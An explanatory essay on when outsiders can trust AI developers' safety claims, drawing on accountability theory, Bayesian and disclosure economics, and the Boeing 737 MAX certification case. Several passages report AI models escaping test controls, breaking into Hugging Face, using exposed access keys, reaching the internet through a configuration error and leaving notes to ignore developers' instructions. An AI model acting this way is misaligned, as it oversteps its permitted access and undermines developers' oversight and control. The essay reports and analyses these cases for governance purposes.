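# Transparency and accountability as conditions for trusting an AI developer's claims about responsible deployment

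## What developers claim about safe deployment, and who can check it

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and decides who may use them and how. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. They build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time. Developers say that they test these models for dangerous abilities, hold back what is too dangerous and release the rest responsibly. Outsiders mostly have to take this on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all get stricter third-party checks than AI systems do. The usual remedies are transparency and accountability. In practice a developer can offer one without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing.

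### What a developer decides

Deployment means putting a model to use, and developers usually have several ways to do it. A developer can release a model gradually, restrict it to approved users, or host it on its own servers so that customers can send it requests without having a copy. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), different levels of risk may call for different deployment options.

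Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it, for work such as writing the company's software, analysing experiments and helping to design the next model. Employees may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may give it permissions that no customer's copy gets, such as running code on company servers or launching training runs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work inside the company, even when the public can use the same model. Their definition seems more useful for safety, because a chatbot with write access to a training pipeline can do damage that it couldn't do in a browser.

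OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, follows the usual order of steps. OpenAI first identifies the harms it will look for: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over the model. It then runs evaluations, which are tests whose scores serve as a proxy for the real danger, and compares the results with a set of risk tiers. For example, a model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If the scores suggest that a model has reached a new tier, the company looks for further evidence, such as results from experts who try to draw out the dangerous behaviour by hand. It then applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is,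 staff record their reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and the company may approve the model for internal use and for release. After that, the company relies on monitoring and an incident response plan.

OpenAI approves safeguards internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outside users. According to EconoTimes' summary of the document, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each next stage. Employees can therefore use a model before anyone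 outside the company has used it.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a "voluntary framework".

### The claims inside "we deployed this model responsibly"

A developer that says it deployed a model responsibly is making at least five claims. Each rests on different evidence, and the developer holds most of it.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds the evidence |
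|---|---|---|
| We ran the right tests | Test plans, dates, model versions, tests that staff dropped | The developer, plus any outside tester for its own part |
| The tests found acceptable risk | Full results and records of the model's behaviour | The developer; the public gets the summary it publishes |
| The safeguards work | Results of serious attempts to break them | The developer; after public release, also users, researchers and attackers |
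| The right people decided, on good grounds | Recommendations, objections, the written justification | Management and the board |
| Nothing serious went wrong afterwards | Monitoring logs, incident files, reports from people harmed | The developer, with fragments held by users, victims and regulators |

Summaries of test results seldom give the context needed to interpret them. A model may fail to show a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not try hard enough, so OpenAI treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. An outsider would therefore want to know the exact conditions of each test, but Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely includes them, and rarely shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Even complete results might not settle whether a model has a dangerous ability. In February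 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Safeguards are the only item in the table that outsiders can partly check without the company's help. Anyone with access to a released model can try to get past its filters, and many people do. But outsiders can test a company's monitoring of its own employees' use only if the company gives them access.

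The decision leaves almost no evidence outside the company. A customer cannot tell whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a release or management pushed it through over the group's objection.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company described six further cases that September. In one, a model used exposed access keys that it had found in public code. In another, models wrote notes in their own working summaries to tell their later selves to ignore developers' instructions. The earliest case dated from October 2025, so the public learnt of it about eleven months late. OpenAI also announced a procedure under which any employee may flag a case. Staff then sort cases onto tracks, with publication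 due in six business days for simple cases, twelve for those needing a minor investigation, and longer for complex ones. This is arguably more than most developers had offered, but readers still cannot tell how many cases OpenAI chose the six from. California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026).

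### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means giving outsiders information they can use to judge a claim. Accountability is harder to define. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but his definition also applies fairly well to companies.

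The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences can be a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a fault and leave parliament to act on it. But Bovens argues that unless consequences are possible, there is only "non-committal provision of information".

By this definition a company can be transparent without being accountable, and OpenAI's September disclosures are close to a pure example. The company told the public some unflattering things about its own models. Kai Chen, a research lead there, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide disclosure standard existed and that OpenAI was acting voluntarily. Bovens allows for self-imposed obligations, so voluntary disclosures can still be part of accountability, but these lack a forum. A journalist can ask about the six cases but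 has no power to search the company's files for others.

Accountability can also exist in private. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and to send the state a confidential summary every quarter. This accountability is weak because, on Kwon and Casper's reading, the state doesn't receive the underlying test data and has no independent means of verifying the summaries. The investigation of OpenAI by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, fits the definition better. The state says that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its AI agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Bonta had the power to act on that answer whether or not the public had it, and he sued on 16 November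 2026. The attorney general asks the questions and a court passes judgement, much as Bovens describes for ombudsmen and parliaments. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, though all of these claims remain allegations.

### Who does the checking

A developer's claim can be checked by its own staff, by a party it picks and pays, or by an independent party.

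Self-certification is when a company finds that its own product meets a safety standard and no outside body checks the finding. The term is a little odd, because *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, NTIA, cites a definition of certification as a statement by an independent body that a system has met criteria set in advance. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its scaling policy is a conscientious example of a self-check. The company reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and lengthened the interval to six months. Publishing this counts in Anthropic's favour, but the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, decided how much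 it mattered and changed the rule.

Outside assessment helps, though how much depends on the terms. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from 16 November 2026, that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but it is OpenAI's own pilot, and OpenAI chose the assessors. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant such access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, usually under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Assessors who hope to be invited back also have a reason to be lenient.

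Such checks can still be useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They also describe how government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had let them examine before release. Those testers worked for the state, so no company paid them, but they depended on companies for access. Payment, selection and access each affect a checker's independence, and a checker can be independent in one respect but not another. An academic with only a public chatbot account is highly independent but can verify very little.

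To make auditors fully independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period when moving between audit work and industry. They also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and they propose assurance levels that grade how much an audit's conclusion relies on the company's word. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the paper's co-authors, and such organisations would gain work if auditing spread, so readers have reason to treat the paper's case for more audits with some care. They have less reason to doubt its discussion of conflicts of interest, which goes against these co-authors' own interests.

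Governments could require independent certification before release. NTIA records the main objection, which is that this requirement may protect large incumbents because small firms would find certification harder to obtain.

### What a developer may fairly keep secret

Publishing everything would also create problems. A detailed account of a company's safeguards could help anyone who wants to defeat them, and Charnock and colleagues add that this includes misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Figures on how a developer divides its computing power can reveal a new training run to competitors well before release. News that one company has shifted heavily towards internal use might push its rivals to do the same.

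Their remedy is to give the public a summary, sometimes after a delay, and to give regulators and trusted third parties the details under confidentiality agreements. Companies in other industries routinely give financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers similar access to sensitive records.

Charnock and colleagues also list embarrassment among developers' worries, since admitting that models run with little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. This seems a poor reason for secrecy, because disclosure is meant to allow scrutiny. But a blacked-out paragraph looks the same whether it hides instructions for an attack or an awkward fact. Only someone who has read the full version can tell which, and that is a reason to give a trustworthy outsider access when developers withhold material.

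### Models that outsiders cannot test

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some doubted that models this powerful could ever be safe to release.

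A public release produces evidence even if the developer doesn't want it to, because users complain, researchers test the system, reporters write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper stress that internal deployment doesn't produce this evidence, so regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which systems exist or what they do. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

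Keeping a model internal is probably the cautious choice for some risks, such as misuse by criminals, but it does little about risks that arise inside the company. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as the models become more capable. The Hugging Face break-in had come from models under test. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A misaligned model that does AI research could manipulate safety studies or corrupt its successors' training data, and customers would later receive the resulting models.

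OpenAI has stopped work over such risks. It halted one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in the summer. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. Both pauses may have been the right length, but the public learned about them, and the reasons for them, from OpenAI.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose how long its internally deployed models run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make the models fool their monitors. Neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies which of these facts a developer must disclose.

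## When a developer's safety claim counts as evidence

Outsiders get most of what they know about a frontier model's safety from the company that built it. Judging the company's honesty directly is hard. It is simpler to ask how much less likely the company would have been to make a claim if the claim were false, and the claim is evidence only to that extent. If a developer would announce that its safeguards work whether or not they do, the announcement is not evidence that they work, even when it is true.

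### Bayes' rule and a company's word

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Milgrom (1981), in the economics paper *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth. A neutral signal has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

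Suppose an outsider thinks it 80% likely that the safeguards on a new model work, and the developer then says that the model is safe. The developer would always say this if the safeguards worked, and would say it 90% of the time if they didn't, perhaps because its testers had missed the problem or because management wanted the release anyway. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. The claim therefore raises the odds that the safeguards work from 4 to 1 to about 4.44 to 1, which is a probability of about 82%.

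Now suppose an outside auditor examines the safeguards and gives them a clean report. The auditor would do this 95% of the time if the safeguards worked and 30% of the time if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.17, so the report raises the same 80% probability that the safeguards work to about 93%.

Of 100 developers in this position, 80 have working safeguards, and 76 of those pass the audit. The other 20 have faulty safeguards, and 6 of those pass anyway. So 76 of the 82 clean reports are right, which is the 93%. Of the 18 developers that fail, only 4 have working safeguards, so a bad report would lower the outsider's confidence that the safeguards work from 80% to 22%. The audit can raise confidence because it could also have lowered it. By contrast, 98 of the 100 developers would call their model safe, so the outsider learns very little from hearing one of them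 do so.

People with different initial beliefs can use the same ratio. A sceptic who gives the safeguards only a 20% chance of working would move to about 22% on the company's word and 44% on the clean audit. The sceptic would still have doubts after the audit, but both people should agree that it was much stronger evidence than the statement.

Several pieces of evidence multiply in strength if they are independent of each other, given whether the claim is true or false. A second clean audit with the same error rates would raise the outsider's confidence from 93% to about 98% if the second auditor ran new tests. It would add almost nothing if the second auditor only reread the first one's data. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill makes the same point about newspapers, noting that reading extra copies of the same paper doesn't make its stories more credible.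 Likewise, a developer's claim counts only once as evidence, even if the developer repeats it in a blog post, an interview and a hearing.

Outsiders will seldom know the true probabilities, and the answer can be sensitive to them. The probability that the company would call a faulty model safe usually matters most. If the threat of prosecution cut it from 90% to 30%, the company's claim alone would be about as strong evidence as the clean audit.

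### When nobody on the staff complains

Employees often know more than any auditor, so their silence can be reassuring, but more so if they can object without retaliation. The table extends the invented example to two companies, one where staff can speak safely and one that retaliates against staff who speak up.

| What the outsider observes | Chance if the safeguards work | Chance if they don't | Likelihood ratio | 80% becomes |
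|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint, speaking is safe | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 90% |
| No complaint, the company punishes it | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 80.5% |
| A complaint, speaking is safe | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 40% |
| A complaint, the company punishes it | 2% | 5% | 0.40 | 62% |

Silence at the first company is fairly good evidence, though weaker than the clean audit. At the second company, it raises confidence in the claim by about half a percentage point. Outsiders can't tell the two silences apart, so they need to find out how a company treats people who complain before they count an absence of complaints as evidence. A company that retaliates also can't use its staff's silence as good evidence when its safeguards do work.

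In the last row, a complaint made at personal risk counts for less than an easy one, because fear cuts well-founded complaints to a twelfth of their former level but groundless ones only to a fifth. The risky complaint would count for more if fear mainly deterred people with weak cases. Which of these happens in a real company is an empirical question.

### Cheap talk

The 90% in the example was a guess about incentives, and game theorists have studied how incentives affect what people say. They call a statement cheap talk if it affects people's payoffs only through how listeners respond. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that such talk is never credible and the view that it generally solves the problem.

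In the first example, a firm called Rayco must place a new employee, Sally, in either a demanding or an undemanding job. It wants her in the demanding job only if she is able, and it starts with even odds that she is. Only Sally knows her ability. If she would be bored in a job below her level and stressed in one above it, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can simply ask her. In the second example, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, so she will claim to be able either way. Rayco learns nothing from her answer and gives her the undemanding job, which is its better bet at even odds. If Sally is able, she and Rayco are both worse off than if she had been given the demanding job.

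Like Sally in the second case, a developer that profits from a release whether or not the safeguards work has a reason to say they work either way. If nobody can distinguish a careful developer's word from a careless one's, the careful developer, like the able Sally, gets no credit for its care, so it has a selfish reason to want outside checks.

Most real cases probably lie between these two. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's. They found that the speaker reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in, and that the listener tends to learn more when their interests are closer.

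Suppose, for example, that the strength of a model's safeguards is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start. The developer wants the regulator to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth, but no higher, because the regulator might then allow the model into settings where a failure would ruin the company. An exact figure can't be credible, because the developer would add 0.1, the regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then add another 0.1.

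A regulator can still learn something from a developer that describes its safeguards only as "weak" or "strong". Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, "weak" means below 0.3 and "strong" means above it. The regulator takes the middle of each range, so it estimates 0.15 on hearing "weak" and 0.65 on hearing "strong". A developer whose safeguards are at 0.25 might want the regulator to estimate 0.35. It would say "weak", because 0.15 is closer to 0.35 than 0.65 is. It would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "strong" would exaggerate too much. If the developer wanted to overstate by 0.25 or more, no dividing line would keep it from saying "strong" when its safeguards were weak, and the regulator would learn nothing from either word.

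A safety claim that outsiders cannot check deserves more belief when the developer would suffer if the claim were wrong. A developer has a strong interest in knowing whether its model might sabotage the developer's servers. It has less at stake if the model helps a stranger commit fraud, so its assurances about fraud should count for less unless someone can check them.

The theory may be too cynical. Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests, and that some tell the truth against their interest. They also say that listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

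### Why silence should be bad news

Besides making claims, developers hold test results, which they can publish or withhold. If outsiders can verify whatever a developer publishes, the developer can hide a result but can't lie about it. Economists have an argument that hiding results should fail under those conditions.

Suppose five developers have each measured what share of attacks their safeguards block, and the true figures are 95%, 85%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Outsiders know these figures but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, outsiders assign each developer the average, 64%. The three developers above 64% then gain by publishing. The two that remain average 35%, so the developer with 50% publishes as well. Outsiders can then infer that the one developer still silent has 20%. Economists call this process unravelling.

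Milgrom proved a general version, using a salesman who may report or conceal each piece of data about a product but may not misreport it. Whatever the data, the salesman can reveal all of it, so he never leaves the buyer with an impression worse than the truth. But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy can't be too optimistic on average, so no impression can be better than the truth either. The salesman therefore gains nothing by concealing data, and the buyer assumes that whatever he withholds is unfavourable. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published his version in 1981 in work on warranties.

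Milgrom's buyer is also suspicious of vague wording. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer may infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. Similarly, if a developer says that its model stayed below a danger threshold, readers may infer that it wasn't far below.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. It seems sensible to read a developer's selection of safety tests the same way. If the weakest published result is a 70% block rate, a careful reader should assume that the unpublished results are 70% or lower.

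### Why unravelling fails

In practice, companies withhold plenty of bad news, and audiences don't always assume the worst. Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires that communication costs nothing and that buyers can detect any withholding, and neither condition holds very well for AI developers.

Disclosure can give useful information to attackers and rivals, and preparing it takes staff time. Suppose that, for each of the five developers, publishing is equivalent to losing 30 points of reputation. When all five are silent, outsiders credit each with blocking 64% of attacks, so only the best developer gains by publishing, since 95 minus 30 is 65. The other four average about 56%, and outsiders now credit each of them with that figure. The developer with 85% would net only 55 from publishing, so it stays silent, and so do the other three. Outsiders can't treat silence as proof of failure,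 because the silent developers' safeguards block anything from 20 to 85% of attacks, and the developer with 20% is still credited with about 56%.

Companies may stay silent even when disclosure is free if outsiders don't know whether they have anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One answer economists have developed from his work is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Suppose there are five more developers who never ran the test, and their safeguards would also average 64%. The three tested developers with the highest scores still publish. The silent group now consists of the developers with 50% and 20% and the five untested ones. Outsiders can't tell these seven apart, so they expect the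 group's average of about 56% from each. The developer with 50% therefore does better by staying silent, and the one with 20% gains 36 points.

For AI this is probably the most serious of the failures, because developers decide which tests to run. It also gives them a reason to skip an awkward test or keep quiet about having run it. Milgrom's buyer can in effect verify that the seller has reported everything it knows, but outsiders usually can't verify this about a developer. The six incidents that OpenAI chose to describe in September 2026 are an example. A complete register of the tests a developer has run, even without the results, would bring the meaning of its silence much closer to what it is in the theory.

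A company may also not know what its audience wants to hear, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes as another reason for not disclosing information. This problem is acute for an AI developer. A test showing that its model can find flaws in well-defended computer systems might attract customers and alarm regulators, and the same document reaches both.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument in a simple laboratory game. One player, the sender, privately saw a whole number from one to five. The sender could show it to a second player, the receiver, or leave the message blank, but couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for guesses closer to the truth, while senders earned more for higher guesses. In theory, a receiver who gets a blank should guess one, so every sender with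 a higher number should reveal it.

Senders revealed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of a blank. If a receiver responds to a blank by guessing two and a half, for example, any sender who holds a one or a two profits by withholding it. The players also stated what they expected of each other. Senders' beliefs about receivers were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. They seem to have hidden bad numbers because they correctly expected receivers to guess too high.

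The experiment was a laboratory game with small stakes and no journalists, regulators or rival companies, and professional sceptics who scrutinise the AI industry might do better than the average receiver. But receivers were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback, and the public mostly lacks feedback on developers' safety claims. A player who misreads a blank can learn the true number a minute later, but it may take years, or an accident, for someone to discover that they read too little into a missing safety test.

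### Signals that cost more to fake

If claims are easy to make and silence is ambiguous, a company can try to prove itself by doing something that would be too hard for a company with faulty safeguards. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) surveys the theory. In the standard example, from the economist Michael Spence, an able worker gets an education to show ability that an employer can't observe directly. Education works as a signal in this model, even if it teaches nothing useful, because able workers find it easier to get. If it were equally hard for everyone, less able workers would get it too, and the employer would learn nothing about ability from it. Economists call the first outcome separating, since different types of worker send different signals, and the second pooling.

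A promise to pay for failures can be evidence of safety, just as a warranty can be evidence of quality. A firm that makes good products can promise repairs at little expense, because few will break. Suppose a developer promises to pay $1 billion if its safeguards fail in some defined way, and that being believed is worth $200 million to it. If the safeguards work, the chance of such a failure is 2% and the promise costs $20 million on average. If they don't, the chance is 40% and the promise costs $400 million. Only a developer with working safeguards gains by making the promise, so it is stronger evidence than simply calling the system safe.

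On these figures, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter bluffing. At $100 million, a developer with faulty safeguards would expect to pay $40 million for a benefit of $200 million, so it would make the promise too. Detection matters just as much. If outsiders would notice only half of the failures, a bluffer would expect to pay $200 million on the $1 billion promise and would break even. A promise is also weaker if the developer can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient, as it can with a voluntary safety policy, or if it would go bankrupt before paying.

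Inviting an auditor whose report the developer can't edit or suppress is better evidence that its safeguards work than donating to safety research. The invitation is much riskier for a developer that expects to fail than for one that expects to pass. A donation, however large, costs the same whether or not the developer's safeguards work, so it is weak evidence about them, though it may show something about the company's priorities.

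Sobel points out that in the standard model, every type except the lowest has to spend more on signalling than it would if the facts were public, to avoid being mistaken for a worse type. If careful developers proved themselves through large financial pledges, they would waste money that a reliable inspection could save. Such pledges would probably also favour the richest companies, since a small developer with excellent safeguards may be unable to put $1 billion at risk.

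### O'Neill's objection to transparency

Publishing more may not make a developer's claims more credible, and O'Neill argued in 2002 that it can make matters worse. In her view, deception damages trust but secrecy itself often doesn't, and people can still deceive in public. People who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth", as when head teachers write bland references. Publishing large amounts of unsorted material can also confuse readers more than it informs them.

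She also complains that officials choose performance indicators that are easy to measure, and that institutions then work to score well on them. If one exam board sets easier papers, schools have a reason to use it even if its syllabus is worse. A developer has much the same reason to pick an easy safety benchmark.

O'Neill wants what she calls "intelligent accountability", not less accountability. Institutions would explain themselves to independent people with enough time and experience to judge the evidence, and members of the public should be able to trace a particular claim to its source and check it. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she adds that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. She argues that a campaign to raise trust has the wrong aim, because trust in the untrustworthy mainly benefits cheats.

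Part of her case is weak. She observes that trust fell in polls over the same decades in which institutions became more transparent and more closely audited, and takes this as a sign that these were the wrong remedy. But she also argues convincingly that such polls are poor evidence of whom people actually trust. And if transparency exposed real misconduct, trust ought to have fallen, which would be a success by her own standard.

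Her claim about evasion holds up better, and the invented example shows how much damage evasion could do. Suppose a confidential internal review has the same error rates as the audit, so a clean one would justify 93% confidence that the safeguards work. Suppose also that the reviewers soften their findings once they know the public will read them. A report with no clear warning now appears 98% of the time if the safeguards work and 80% of the time if they don't, so reading one raises an outsider's confidence from 80% to only about 83%. Publication has made the review much weaker evidence, and the company's managers may lose a candid review as well. Still, outsiders would have stayed at 80% if the review had remained confidential, so they gain a little from the softened version.

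It is uncertain how often compulsory publication makes people evasive. Jin and colleagues showed that people hide bad results when disclosure is voluntary, but that doesn't show that compulsory publication makes them evasive. Forbidding evasion may also lead people to disclose less. Stanford's business school describes a model by Beyer and Dye in which a manager holds two relevant facts and wants investors to think well of the firm. If a rule against half-truths stops the manager from releasing only one fact, the manager may release neither. Rules that require specific facts, such as the number of attacks tried and the number that succeeded, plausibly leave less room for both evasion and silence than rules that require a general account of safety. But they are also easier to game, as the schools O'Neill describes game their exams, so someone competent has to check that the test was hard.

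O'Neill seems right about the aim. Among the 100 developers in the example, the audit makes outsiders more confident in 82 and much less confident in 18. Those 18 results are a large part of the audit's value to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, even though a public relations department would count them as a loss. Popularity is no substitute for an audit, because people may use a chatbot just as happily whether or not its safeguards against weapons-making work. O'Neill similarly mocks the advertiser's claim that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit can't be wrong.

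If the public relies on expert judges, it still has to decide whether to trust them. O'Neill accepts this, saying that all guarantees are incomplete and that at some point people just have to trust. She also insists that accountability should give non-experts evidence they can use, and some of that evidence is simple. In the example, an honest auditor passes 82% of developers, so it would pass 20 in a row only about 2% of the time. A reader who knows nothing about AI but sees 20 clean reports in a row has good reason to ask whether those developers were unusually careful or the auditor was unusually lenient.

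## How self-certification works and where it failed: the Boeing 737 MAX

A company can test its product carefully and still give outsiders little reason to rely on the result. Six questions help to separate responsible deployment from self-certification:

1. Who sets the standard?
2. Who runs the tests?
3. Who sees the failures, including those that staff explain away?
4. Who decides that the product is safe enough?
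5. Who bears the cost if that decision is wrong?
6. Who can reverse it?

In pure self-certification, the company runs the tests, sees the failures and decides whether to release, while other people bear much of the harm if it is wrong. Responsible deployment doesn't need an outsider at every step, and most industries let manufacturers run their own tests. But someone who answers to the people at risk should see the failures and be able to stop the release.

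Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The case is instructive because a government agency was supposed to ensure both transparency and accountability. Much of what the public knows about it comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so its judgements deserve some caution, but it draws heavily on Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records.

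### How the regulator delegated certification

No American airliner may carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. The law lets the FAA delegate much of this checking to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's employees.

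For decades the FAA appointed these people individually. Many were paid by the company, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created a programme, fully implemented in 2009, under which Boeing appointed and managed them. By the time of the MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives". They communicated with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers and advisers, partly so that the agency would not receive too many inquiries. The FAA office that oversaw the representatives had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

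The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work to Boeing and keep anything new or safety-critical for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

That same month, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. The two executives who had led the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but didn't consider undue pressure a significant problem. The FAA was relying on the representatives to report problems. If almost a third of them feared the consequences of reporting pressure, a lack of reports about other matters was weak evidence that there were no problems.

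### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS took its input from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

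Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Under FAA guidance, pilots should be able to respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

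In June 2013, Boeing staff discussed what to call the system. According to the minutes, emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. An authorized representative agreed. A Boeing lawyer later objected that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the same minutes, the team planned to use that name internally.

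In March 2016, the heads of the programme approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's stabiliser, the movable surface at the tail, further at low speed. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of how the system might fail. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The FAA is partly to blame, because its test pilots knew and didn't tell the other offices. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

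Boeing also withheld information from the FAA and the airlines about a fault in an alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 it reported to its supplier that the alert didn't work on most MAX aircraft, and an authorized representative accepted a plan to delay the repair until 2020. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

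The faulty alert broke the terms of the aircraft's certificate, but Boeing had no specific obligation to share the ten-second result. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the most troubling part of the case for anyone who relies on self-certification is that Boeing's employees could certify compliance without checking the FAA's assumption about how fast pilots react against Boeing's own contrary evidence.

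### Warnings inside Boeing

Some Boeing engineers had identified the danger, but their concerns never reached the FAA. In December 2015, an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised the problem of faulty sensor readings. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, but added that "the pilot could fight the MCAS input" and end up badly out of trim, which is close to what happened in both crashes. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded there was "No real requirement violation".

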